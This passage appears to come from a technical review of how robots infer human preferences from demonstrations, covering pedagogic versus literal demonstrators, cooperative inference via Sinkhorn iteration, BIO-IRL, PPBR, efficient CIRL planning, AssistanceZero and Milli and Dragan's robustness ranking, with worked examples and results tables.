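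The experimenters paid some of the 59 participants for reaching the goal and promised the others a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. The model predicted a difference between the groups for two of the goals, and each participant had three attempts at each. Participants who were showing a partner what to do took the more distinctive route in 1.8 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The participants who were showing also swerved more on their way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

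The second experiment is closer to the problem of inferring θ. On a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty when stepped on. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe, and each completed the task once for each of the eight combinations of safe and penalised colours. Half of them just did the task. The other half also expected a partner to watch them and then use that information on a different grid, and they expected the partner's points to be added to their own bonus.

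Ho and colleagues found that the second group spread their steps over more of the safe colours. They also stayed on coloured tiles even when white tiles, which everyone knew were safe, were nearby. They revisited squares 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Some moved back and forth across the border between two safe colours, as the model predicts when extra steps carry little penalty.

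The extra steps took time but lost no points, and the two groups earned the same rewards on average. The experiment therefore shows that people change their behaviour to teach, but it doesn't test whether they will give up reward to do so, as the theorem about paperclips and staples predicts.

A later experiment, in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), comes closer. Participants lost one point for every step and were asked to show which tiles would let someone jump over dangerous ones. A model in which people plan to influence an observer's beliefs, and may take extra or risky jumps to do so, predicted their behaviour better than simpler models. But the participants were teaching how the world works rather than what they valued.

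The 2020 paper also fits both kinds of model to each person in the coloured-tile experiment. Adding a teaching motive greatly improved the fit for the group that was showing, but did not significantly improve it for the group that just did the task. The improvement varied widely between individuals, with a mean of 13.5 (standard deviation 8.8) in the showing group and 3.5 (standard deviation 4.6) in the other. The groups overlap, so asking someone to teach does not guarantee a pedagogic demonstration.

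### Whether learners benefit

Ho and colleagues used a standard IRL algorithm to estimate the most likely θ from the human trajectories in the coloured-tile experiment. Overall, its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from people who were showing. This algorithm is a literal robot, so a person's effort to teach can help even a robot that doesn't account for it.

In the 2018 study, new participants took the robot's place. Each watched one of the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5. Independently, the experimenters told half of the observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours, which multiplied the odds by 1.14. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore mattered more than the observer's assumptions about it. If 75% of judgments would otherwise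 be correct, the first effect would raise this to about 82% and the second to about 77%.

In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people taught each other in a cooperative game while perceiving different things. This difference in perception harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. The advantage of demonstration may extend to robots whose sensors detect different things from human eyes, though the learners in the study were people.

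### Training the teacher

People who choose poor demonstrations can be trained to choose better ones. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) used advice derived from machine teaching to train novices, who had only 8 demonstrations to teach a robot a motor skill. The training improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills that were new to them.

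Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tested whether such an improvement lasts. They divided 20 novices into two groups, who gave 30 demonstrations per task by moving real objects with their hands. Between the tests, both groups practised with another 90 demonstrations, but only one group saw coloured cues in an augmented reality headset that marked a good path, grip and speed. Neither group saw cues during the tests, and the researchers trained a new robot policy on each person's set of test demonstrations.

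| Task | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

The figures are the robot's success rates. Practice alone did not help the untrained group, although all of their demonstrations completed the task. The study had ten people in each group and one type of robot, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings, but the differences were large. The trained group led by 60 and 66 percentage points right after training, and by 24 and 39 points two months later. The later tasks were different, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the skill had faded.

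The robot in this study copies actions instead of inferring θ, so its ideal teacher behaves differently from the people on the coloured tiles. In simulation, it learned to grasp an object 87.5% of the time when all its demonstrations followed similar paths at similar speeds with the same grip. Its success rate fell to 10% when the paths varied, and to 2.5% when the grips or timing varied. The wandering that helped an IRL algorithm learn which colours were safe could therefore make demonstrations worse for a robot that copies actions. A cooperative person needs to know how the robot learns to be able to choose a good demonstration.

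## How a robot infers more when it knows it is being taught

A good teacher can help a literal robot, but the robot gets only part of the benefit because it treats every demonstration as the work of someone who was just doing the task. A pragmatic robot works out what a teacher with reward weights θ would have shown and uses that as its likelihood. Bayes' rule stays the same:

P(θ | d) ∝ P(θ) · P(a teacher with weights θ chooses d).

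The change can matter a lot, even in the lawn example. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and only two equally likely candidates remain, (1, −1) and (1, −2), which differ in how much the person minds grass. Route A, across the grass, is as good as route B under (1, −1) but worse under (1, −2), and nobody takes route C.

A literal demonstrator with weights (1, −1) takes A half the time and B the other half, and one with weights (1, −2) always takes B. Each walk along B therefore doubles the odds in favour of (1, −2), and after n such walks a literal robot gives (1, −2) a probability of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). This is 67% after one walk, 80% after two and 97% after five.

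A pragmatic robot, which knows it is being taught, needs only one demonstration. Suppose a person with weights (1, −1) wants to teach. Routes A and B are both worth 1 to them, so they choose the one that would teach a literal robot more. Route A would make a literal robot certain of the true weights, since nobody with weights (1, −2) would take it, while B would leave it only 33% confident in them. The person therefore takes A. If the pragmatic robot sees B instead, the weights must be (1, −2), because a teacher with weights (1, −1) would have taken A.

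Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use almost the same situation. Their robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind grass is normally equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but always uses the grass when teaching. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, therefore learns more from a walk on the pavement than a literal robot does.

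The robot's certainty depends on the teacher always picking the most informative route. In the 2016 model from Ho and colleagues, α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative routes. If α = 1, someone with weights (1, −1) takes B a quarter of the time, so one walk along B makes a pragmatic robot only 80% certain. If α = 3, they take B once in 28 walks, and the robot becomes 97% certain. A pragmatic robot therefore has to assume both that the person is teaching and how strongly they favour informative routes.

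### Reasoning back and forth

If the robot expects teaching, the person can take that into account, and the robot can allow for this in turn. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) defines the end point of this process as a pair of equations that must hold together:

P_robot(θ | d) ∝ P_person(d | θ) · P(θ)

P_person(d | θ) ∝ P_robot(θ | d) · P(d)

The first equation is Bayes' rule. In the second, the person prefers demonstrations that lead the robot to the right θ, and P(d) allows for a prior preference for some demonstrations. When both priors are uniform, *Sinkhorn iteration* solves the equations. It starts with a table of the literal likelihoods, with a row for each demonstration and a column for each θ. It divides every row by its sum, then every column by its sum, and repeats these two steps.

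In the lawn example, it gives these numbers:

| Round | Chance that a person with (1, −1) takes B | Robot's probability for (1, −2) after one B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Reaching the 97% that the literal robot gets from five walks takes 15 rounds of calculation, but the person only has to walk to the door once.

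*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) works through a table with the same structure and proves that the iteration converges for every table without an empty row or column. It measures success by the average probability that the robot infers the right θ. When there are as many demonstrations as candidates, this average reaches 1 only if there is exactly one way to assign each candidate a different demonstration that it allows. The lawn example meets this condition because a person with weights (1, −2) can only take B, which leaves A for (1, −1).

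If the person makes mistakes, every route is possible under every candidate, so there is more than one such pairing and the robot can never be certain. Wang and colleagues show that the iteration preserves certain ratios between products of the table's entries, and these ratios determine the limit. Suppose a fence closes route C and the person is Boltzmann-rational. The ratio is then exp(β), and the robot's probability for (1, −2) after one walk along B converges to 1/(1 + exp(−β/2)):

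| β | Literal robot | Limit of the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Without limit | 0.67 | 1 |

The recursion adds very little when the person is error-prone, because the robot can't tell whether an unusual route was a deliberate signal or a mistake.

It also adds nothing when there are fewer possible demonstrations than candidates. If we restore the third candidate, (1, 0), and the person again chooses perfectly, someone with weights (1, 0) always takes A, someone with (1, −2) always takes B, and someone with (1, −1) has no route of their own. After a walk along B, a literal robot gives the three candidates probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Further rounds leave these numbers unchanged, because the table already satisfies both equations.

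*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) extends the solution to unequal priors and proves that the recursion is a special case of optimal transport, the mathematical study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers demonstrations that arrive one at a time. After each one, the person and the robot rebuild the table from the robot's current belief, so the best second demonstration depends on what the first one left unclear.

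In all these versions, as in the 2016 model, the person cares only about the accuracy of the robot's inference, not about reward. This is harmless in the lawn example because A and B are worth the same to the person.

### Scoring a demonstration as a lesson

The recursion needs a list of all possible demonstrations, which is far too long when a demonstration is a trajectory through a large world. Brown and Niekum avoid the list in a method they call Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It keeps the ordinary action-level likelihood and multiplies it by a term for how informative the demonstrations D would be if θ were true:

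P(D | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, θ)) · Π P(a | s, θ).

The gap compares the person's demonstrations with the ones a good teacher of θ would have given:

1. Find the optimal policy for θ and the half-spaces that bound its behavioural equivalence class.
2. List the half-spaces that the person's demonstrations imply under this policy.
3. Use Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), the method that picks a small teaching set, to find demonstrations for θ, and keep as many as the person gave.
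4. Score both sets by how closely their half-spaces match those of the equivalence class. Two half-spaces count as similar if the vectors perpendicular to their boundaries point in similar directions.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

If someone teaching θ could have done much better with the same number of trajectories, the gap is large and θ becomes less probable. The designer sets λ according to how confident they are that the person is teaching. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

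Brown and Niekum illustrate the method with a chain of orange, white and black states, where the robot sees one trajectory that fits several policies. Ordinary Bayesian IRL gives these policies the same likelihood. A demonstrator who always preferred black to white and orange would have taught that preference best by starting at the left end and walking all the way to the right, which this demonstrator did not do. BIO-IRL gives the highest likelihood to a policy that treats orange and black as equally good and better than white.

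They also tested the method on a simulated sorting task, in which the demonstrator moves a ball from somewhere on a table to one of four bins at the corners. They divided the table into a 6 × 6 grid. The five features mark the four bins and the table. SCOT produced the demonstrations for 50 random sets of weights, and both robots received them one at a time. With λ = 100, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL, measured by both wrong actions and lost reward.

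This test suits BIO-IRL unusually well because SCOT was the teacher and the robot judges each demonstration by comparing it with SCOT's output. It shows how much a robot can gain when it knows exactly how its teacher chooses demonstrations. BIO-IRL's extra computation is moderate because ordinary Bayesian IRL already needs the optimal policy for each θ it considers, and the robot can reuse stored half-spaces while the policy stays the same.

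BIO-IRL would not reliably solve the lawn example. To teach (1, −1) fully, a person has to walk along both A and B to show that they are equally good. B is about as good a first demonstration of this as A, so seeing B alone is little or no evidence against (1, −1) unless λ is very large. The gap measures how well a demonstration determines the policy for θ, whereas the recursion measures how well it separates θ from the other candidates.

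### The ceiling on literal inference

Both methods treat the robot's inference as the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac bring in the robot's next action, and with it the reward. Their method, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), published in July 2026, reasons through four levels:

- **H0** is a Boltzmann-rational person who acts as if working alone.
- **R1** is a literal robot that expects H0. It usually makes the best reply, but sometimes makes a worse one.
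- **H2** is a person who expects R1 and weighs both what an action achieves directly and how R1 is likely to reply.
- **R3** is a pragmatic robot that expects H2 and makes the best reply.

Only R3 acts in the world. It simulates the other three to work out what the person meant.

The example is a building task with two possible goals, a wide shape and a tall shape. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the person and the robot each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The reward is 1 for each correctly placed block and -1 for each wrongly placed one.

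Suppose the person puts a block at the side. This is the only correct move for the wide shape, but one of two for the tall shape, so a perfect H0 makes it with probability 1 or 1/2. If R1 initially gave the wide shape a probability of b, its posterior is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*, because the literal robot cannot become certain however rational it assumes the person is. With b = 1/2, the ceiling is 2/3, the same as after one walk along B. More generally, if the action is one of k optimal actions for the true goal and one of m optimal actions for the only rival goal, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

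When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. If they put their block at the side, the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its own block on top. If they put their block on top, the robot puts its own at the side, which completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term because no action available to the person would correct it.

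### How one action can settle the goal

H2 breaks the tie by considering how R1 might go wrong. Take b = 0.2, so that R1's posterior for the wide shape is 1/3 after a block at the side. Suppose R1 chooses its reply with β = 1. Someone who wants the tall shape can then expect the following:

| Person's block | R1's belief in the tall shape | Chance of the right reply | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
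| At the side | 67% | 66% | 1.32 |
| On top | 100% | 88% | 1.76 |

Both blocks are equally correct, but the one on top leaves R1 in no doubt, which makes a mistake less likely. A perfect H2 who wants the tall shape therefore always puts the block on top. Someone who wants the wide shape puts it at the side, which is worth 0.68 to them, rather than −0.24 for the top. When R3 sees a block at the side, it can be certain the person wants the wide shape, even though it initially considered this unlikely.

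If H2 is only Boltzmann-rational, R3's posterior for the wide shape is 0.71 with β = 5 and 0.95 with β = 10. Both are well above the literal ceiling of 0.33.

The argument relies on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would complete the tall shape after either first move, and a person who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer either move. When b is below 1/3, H2's preference shrinks exponentially as R1's β grows, so H2 must be correspondingly more rational for the signal to stay clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting convention to a *Schelling focal point*, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. The person needs to follow this convention but doesn't have to do the calculation behind it.

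Two conditions together guarantee that the robot is certain of the goal after one action and that the pair solves the whole game optimally. First, H2's best actions for different goals must not overlap, so that every goal has at least one action of its own. Second, the person's action must signal the goal without reducing the reward the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. Further levels of reasoning then can't help, because the pair already does as well as if both knew the goal.

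The lawn example with two candidates fits this pattern, since A can stand for (1, −1) and B for (1, −2) without the person losing any reward. With three candidates, the first condition fails unless the person uses route C, which lowers their reward by 1. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 of reward on their own two items to get the even batch from the robot.

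PPBR checks both conditions and, if they hold, returns the signals for each goal. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, about as much as planning with a known goal. If an action is best for more than one goal, PPBR reports that the conditions fail. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case for future work. They test PPBR only on the building task with two goals.

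### Planning for both players

In a full CIRL game, the robot acts in every round, and its actions affect what the person can show it next. It may have to choose between helping now and waiting for a clearer signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced this problem to single-agent planning by imagining a coordinator who doesn't know θ. In each round, the coordinator assigns the robot an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The person then takes the action named for the true θ.

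*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates this with a cooking example. The person wants one of several recipes, but the robot doesn't know which. In each round, each of them can prepare one ingredient or nothing. One possible rule for the person is to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup.

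The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of recipes. If the person has |A_H| actions and there are |Θ| possible values of θ, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each rule with any robot action. With two ingredients and the option to do nothing, each player has 3 actions. The coordinator then has 3² × 3 = 27 options for two recipes and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 for six.

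Malik and colleagues remove the rules. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so when it considers a robot plan, it already knows how the robot will respond to each action the person might take. The person knows θ and can therefore work out which action is best. The planner can do the same calculation for every θ and ignore all the other rules. If σ is a plan that starts with the robot action a_R and continues with the plan σ(a) after the person takes action a, its value is

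V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_a Σ T(s′ | s, a, a_R) · V_σ(a)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum over a replaces the search over rules, and the coordinator's options shrink to the robot's 3 actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this modified Bellman update still finds an optimal solution.

The update also works for people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities or by any other rule based on Q-values. These Q-values depend on the robot's future responses, so the planner still models the person as taking the robot's learning into account.

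With two ingredients, these are the times in seconds to find an optimal robot policy:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both the standard update and the modified one. With three ingredients, the standard update failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the modified update into two approximate planners, one of which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. With four recipes and four ingredients, this planner achieved an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 without the update. Their largest cooking problem had about 10 billion states.

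The modified update removes the exponential computation that the person's rules required, but the robot still has to plan over its possible beliefs, which is hard. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which had already derived a related update for Boltzmann-rational people, notes that planning with partial information is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

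### When doing nothing is a signal

Malik and colleagues compared this solution with a literal pairing, in which the person cooks as if alone and the robot infers the recipe on that assumption. With three ingredients, the cooperative pair always prepared the right recipe. The literal pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

In one case with two recipes, a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A literal person who wants soup then chooses at random among all three ingredients, while one who wants a sandwich chooses at random between meat and bread. If the robot sees the person choose bread, it assigns a sandwich a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. This is the inference ceiling again, with k = 2 and m = 3.

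In the cooperative solution, a person who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone working alone would lose time by waiting, but here the person loses none, because the robot has already made the meat and each player can add one bread in the next round.

A different convention would work equally well. If everyone who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, preparing bread could signal a sandwich as clearly as waiting does, and the meal would still be ready after two rounds. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* warns that there may be several such equilibria, each with its own actions and interpretations. A person and a robot using different ones can misunderstand each other, even if both reason correctly.

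The comparison also changes the person's teaching and the robot's inference at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the improvement.

In a pilot study, 12 people each cooked on a computer with both a literal and a pragmatic robot, with two to five possible recipes. The researchers told them which robot expected to be taught. Participants succeeded clearly more often with the pragmatic robot when there were five recipes, but about equally often with both robots when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

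### Ten to the power of 400 possible goals

A robot can't plan exactly when it can't list the possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types. θ is the whole blueprint instead of a list of weights, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Each correct change to the building adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

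Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the game by fixing a model of the person, then training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. This turns the game into a single-agent problem, but PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, still failed. Early in training, the assistant had too little information to place blocks correctly, so it mostly received penalties and learned to build almost nothing.

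AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location of the blueprint;
- a prediction of the person's next action;
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come;
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action.

The network's first output is an approximate posterior over θ. A search procedure uses this posterior to estimate the reward for possible actions and uses the second output to predict how the person will respond. The search can then look several steps ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess, although the assistant knows neither the blueprint nor the person's next move. During training, the network learns to imitate the search results.

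With a simulated person and houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when it used the network's suggestions directly, without searching, so the improvement comes from training with search rather than from extra computation during the game.

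The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with a skilled human assistant. A model trained with PPO to approximate a Boltzmann-rational builder predicted their actions very poorly, with a cross-entropy of 12.2 (lower is better). The model they chose combines imitation of the recorded players with planning, and scored 2.0 on people building alone. It also completed houses at about the same rate as real people, while the Boltzmann-like model built them far too fast.

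In the final test, real people built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them, so a single correction could change its estimate of a whole wall.

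This is close to learning from a few demonstrations, since the assistant sees only part of one building session before it has to act. It can still infer a lot because it has learned from many other houses what houses tend to look like. But Laidlaw and colleagues do not solve jointly for the strategies of a person who teaches and a robot that interprets the person's actions as teaching. Any teaching in their model of the person comes from the recorded players, and the model doesn't adjust its strategy to make the new assistant more useful.

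### Guarantees over many rounds

AssistanceZero works well in practice but has no guarantee of finding a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that the two players repeat many times. In each of the T rounds, the person sees θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant then learns how much reward the two of them received.

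*Assistance regret* measures failure by comparing the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Finding this pair is difficult because the number of possible pairs grows exponentially. With N values of θ, M_H actions for the person and M_A for the assistant, the person has M_H^N possible policies and the assistant has M_A^(M_H).

A property called *submodularity* makes an approximate solution possible. The robot's policy is a list of replies, one for each action the person can take, and a new reply adds less reward when the list already contains others. In the office-supplies game, if the robot's only reply is to answer one of each item with 50 of each, the two players earn 51 in total. If the robot already has suitable replies to two staples and to two paperclips, they earn 69 on average, and adding the reply of 50 of each raises this only to 69.27.

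Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to design efficient algorithms for both players, with a guarantee measured against 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

The total shortfall from this benchmark over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guaranteed rate is slow, since reducing the bound on this average by a factor of 10 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The person's algorithm changes policy only rarely, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly after each change.

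If the person and the assistant agree on a code before the game, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and the same tenfold reduction takes only about 100 times as many rounds. The code assigns a sequence of the person's actions to each assistant policy, so the person can communicate a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it by trial and error. This rate is the best possible in T, up to logarithmic factors.

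These guarantees apply to long relationships in which both sides follow a prescribed algorithm and the person's preferences do not change in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to long tasks with a single, fixed preference, the situation a robot faces when it watches someone a few times and then has to work alone.

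## What goes wrong when the robot misjudges the demonstrator

A pragmatic robot can learn a person's weights from one walk past the lawn because it assumes that the person chose the route to teach it. That assumption is false if the person only wants to get to the door. A literal robot makes the opposite mistake if it treats a deliberate lesson as ordinary behaviour. A robot often can't tell which kind of person it is watching, so Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse.

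### Which mistake costs more

In the lawn example, suppose (1, −1) and (1, −2) are equally likely at the start and the person never makes mistakes. A literal person with weights (1, −1) likes routes A and B equally, and may take B. If so, the literal robot still gives the true weights a probability of 33%, but the pragmatic robot becomes certain of (1, −2), because a teacher with weights (1, −1) would have taken A. Half of all literal people with weights (1, −1) will take B and mislead the pragmatic robot this way.

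The error is also hard to undo. If the same person takes A the next day, the literal robot becomes certain of the right weights. The pragmatic robot has already given those weights zero probability, and nobody with weights (1, −2) takes A, so Bayes' rule gives it no posterior. With a softer model of teaching (α = 3), the robot is 97% sure of the wrong weights after the first walk, but the second still corrects it.

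Suppose the robot then works alone in a larger garden, where a short cut saves 9 units of time and crosses 5 units of grass. The short cut is worth 4 to a person with weights (1, −1) and −1 to a person with weights (1, −2), while the pavement is worth 0 to both. After a walk along B, the literal robot calculates an expected value of 4/3 − 2/3, or 0.67, for the short cut and takes it, while the pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. After a walk along A, both robots take the short cut.

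| Person | Robot | Reward if θ = (1, −1) | Reward if θ = (1, −2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot, and U for the payoff. Then

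U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with a pedagogic person.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because the pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with a literal person.

The first and third lines assume that each robot has an exact model of the person it expects and responds to that person perfectly. The second line assumes much less about the person, who only has to teach at least as well as they would by acting literally. It would not hold if the person tried to help but confused the robot. The payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

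Despite the ranking, the pragmatic robot is sometimes the better choice. In the garden, the literal robot earns 1.5 on average whoever it watches, while the pragmatic robot earns 2 with teachers and 1 with everyone else. The pragmatic robot therefore earns more on average if more than half the people teach.

### A test on people

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 participants and eight possible rewards. Both robots started with equal probabilities for all eight rewards, observed a demonstration and then selected the most probable reward. The robots' models of people used the settings that had best matched the human demonstrations in earlier work.

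The pragmatic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task, as the theory predicts. It was significantly less accurate with them than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem lay in how real teachers differ from the model.

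Some of the people who were supposed to teach apparently didn't. The teaching model fit better for only 70% of the teaching group, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people follow the teaching model and the rest act literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

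They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and acting literally from step to step. An even mixture fitted the teaching group best overall, and the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who followed that mixture. When each simulated person had a separate mixture, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%, so variation between people caused most of the loss in accuracy.

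This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that the pragmatic robot is more sensitive to these departures. The evidence comes from one task and one model of teaching, so a different teaching model might do better.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found a similar risk in simulations where people choose which type of feedback to give. A robot can treat that choice as a further clue to what the person wants. This helps if the person chose strategically, but leads to high regret if they did not.

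### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its inferences. They used the even mixture, which predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either pure model did.

They use a small example to show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inference. In terms of routes, there are two kinds of people, θ₁ and θ₂, and nine recorded walks. People of the first kind took route 1 twice and route 2 once. People of the second kind took route 2 twice and route 3 four times. Two models give these probabilities:

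| Model and person | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the recorded frequencies exactly. It gives the nine walks a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or 0.0033, four times the second model's probability.

Now let a robot infer who took each walk, starting from equal odds. Routes 1 and 3 identify the person under both models. After route 2, the first model leaves the odds even, while the second favours θ₂ by 2 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the right person yields (1/2)³ = 0.125 for the first model and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 for the second. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison.)

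The second model badly underestimates how often θ₂ takes route 3, but this does no harm because only θ₂ takes that route. Its advantage on route 2 arises because the robot's prior for θ₂ is one half, although two thirds of the recorded walks belong to θ₂. With the correct prior, the first model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128.

Whatever the prior, if a person has two routes that nobody else would take, a model can be very wrong about how often they choose each one without harming the inference. But a much smaller error about a route that several kinds of people take directly changes the posterior.

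### Noisy teachers and correctable robots

Malik and colleagues had already simulated what happens when the people in a cooperative game make mistakes. They used the cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes, and paired four kinds of people with robots trained to expect each kind. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational. The figures show how often each pair prepared the right recipe:

| Actual person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
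|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect literal person | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal person | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Averaged over the four robots, teachers succeeded more than 90% of the time even when they made mistakes. Literal people succeeded about 70% of the time if they made no mistakes and about 40% if they did. The pattern was the same in a larger set of simulations that included people who sometimes acted at random and people who liked waiting for its own sake.

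These results show that teaching can work even when people do it imperfectly, but not that the robot should expect to be taught. The robot that expected a perfect literal person did just as well with teachers as the two pragmatic robots. With noisy literal people, the robot with the correct model succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36% and 41% for the pragmatic ones. Both findings are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. The 74% in the third row should not exceed the correctly matched robot's 70%, so the difference is probably chance. The simulations also can't show how many real people teach.

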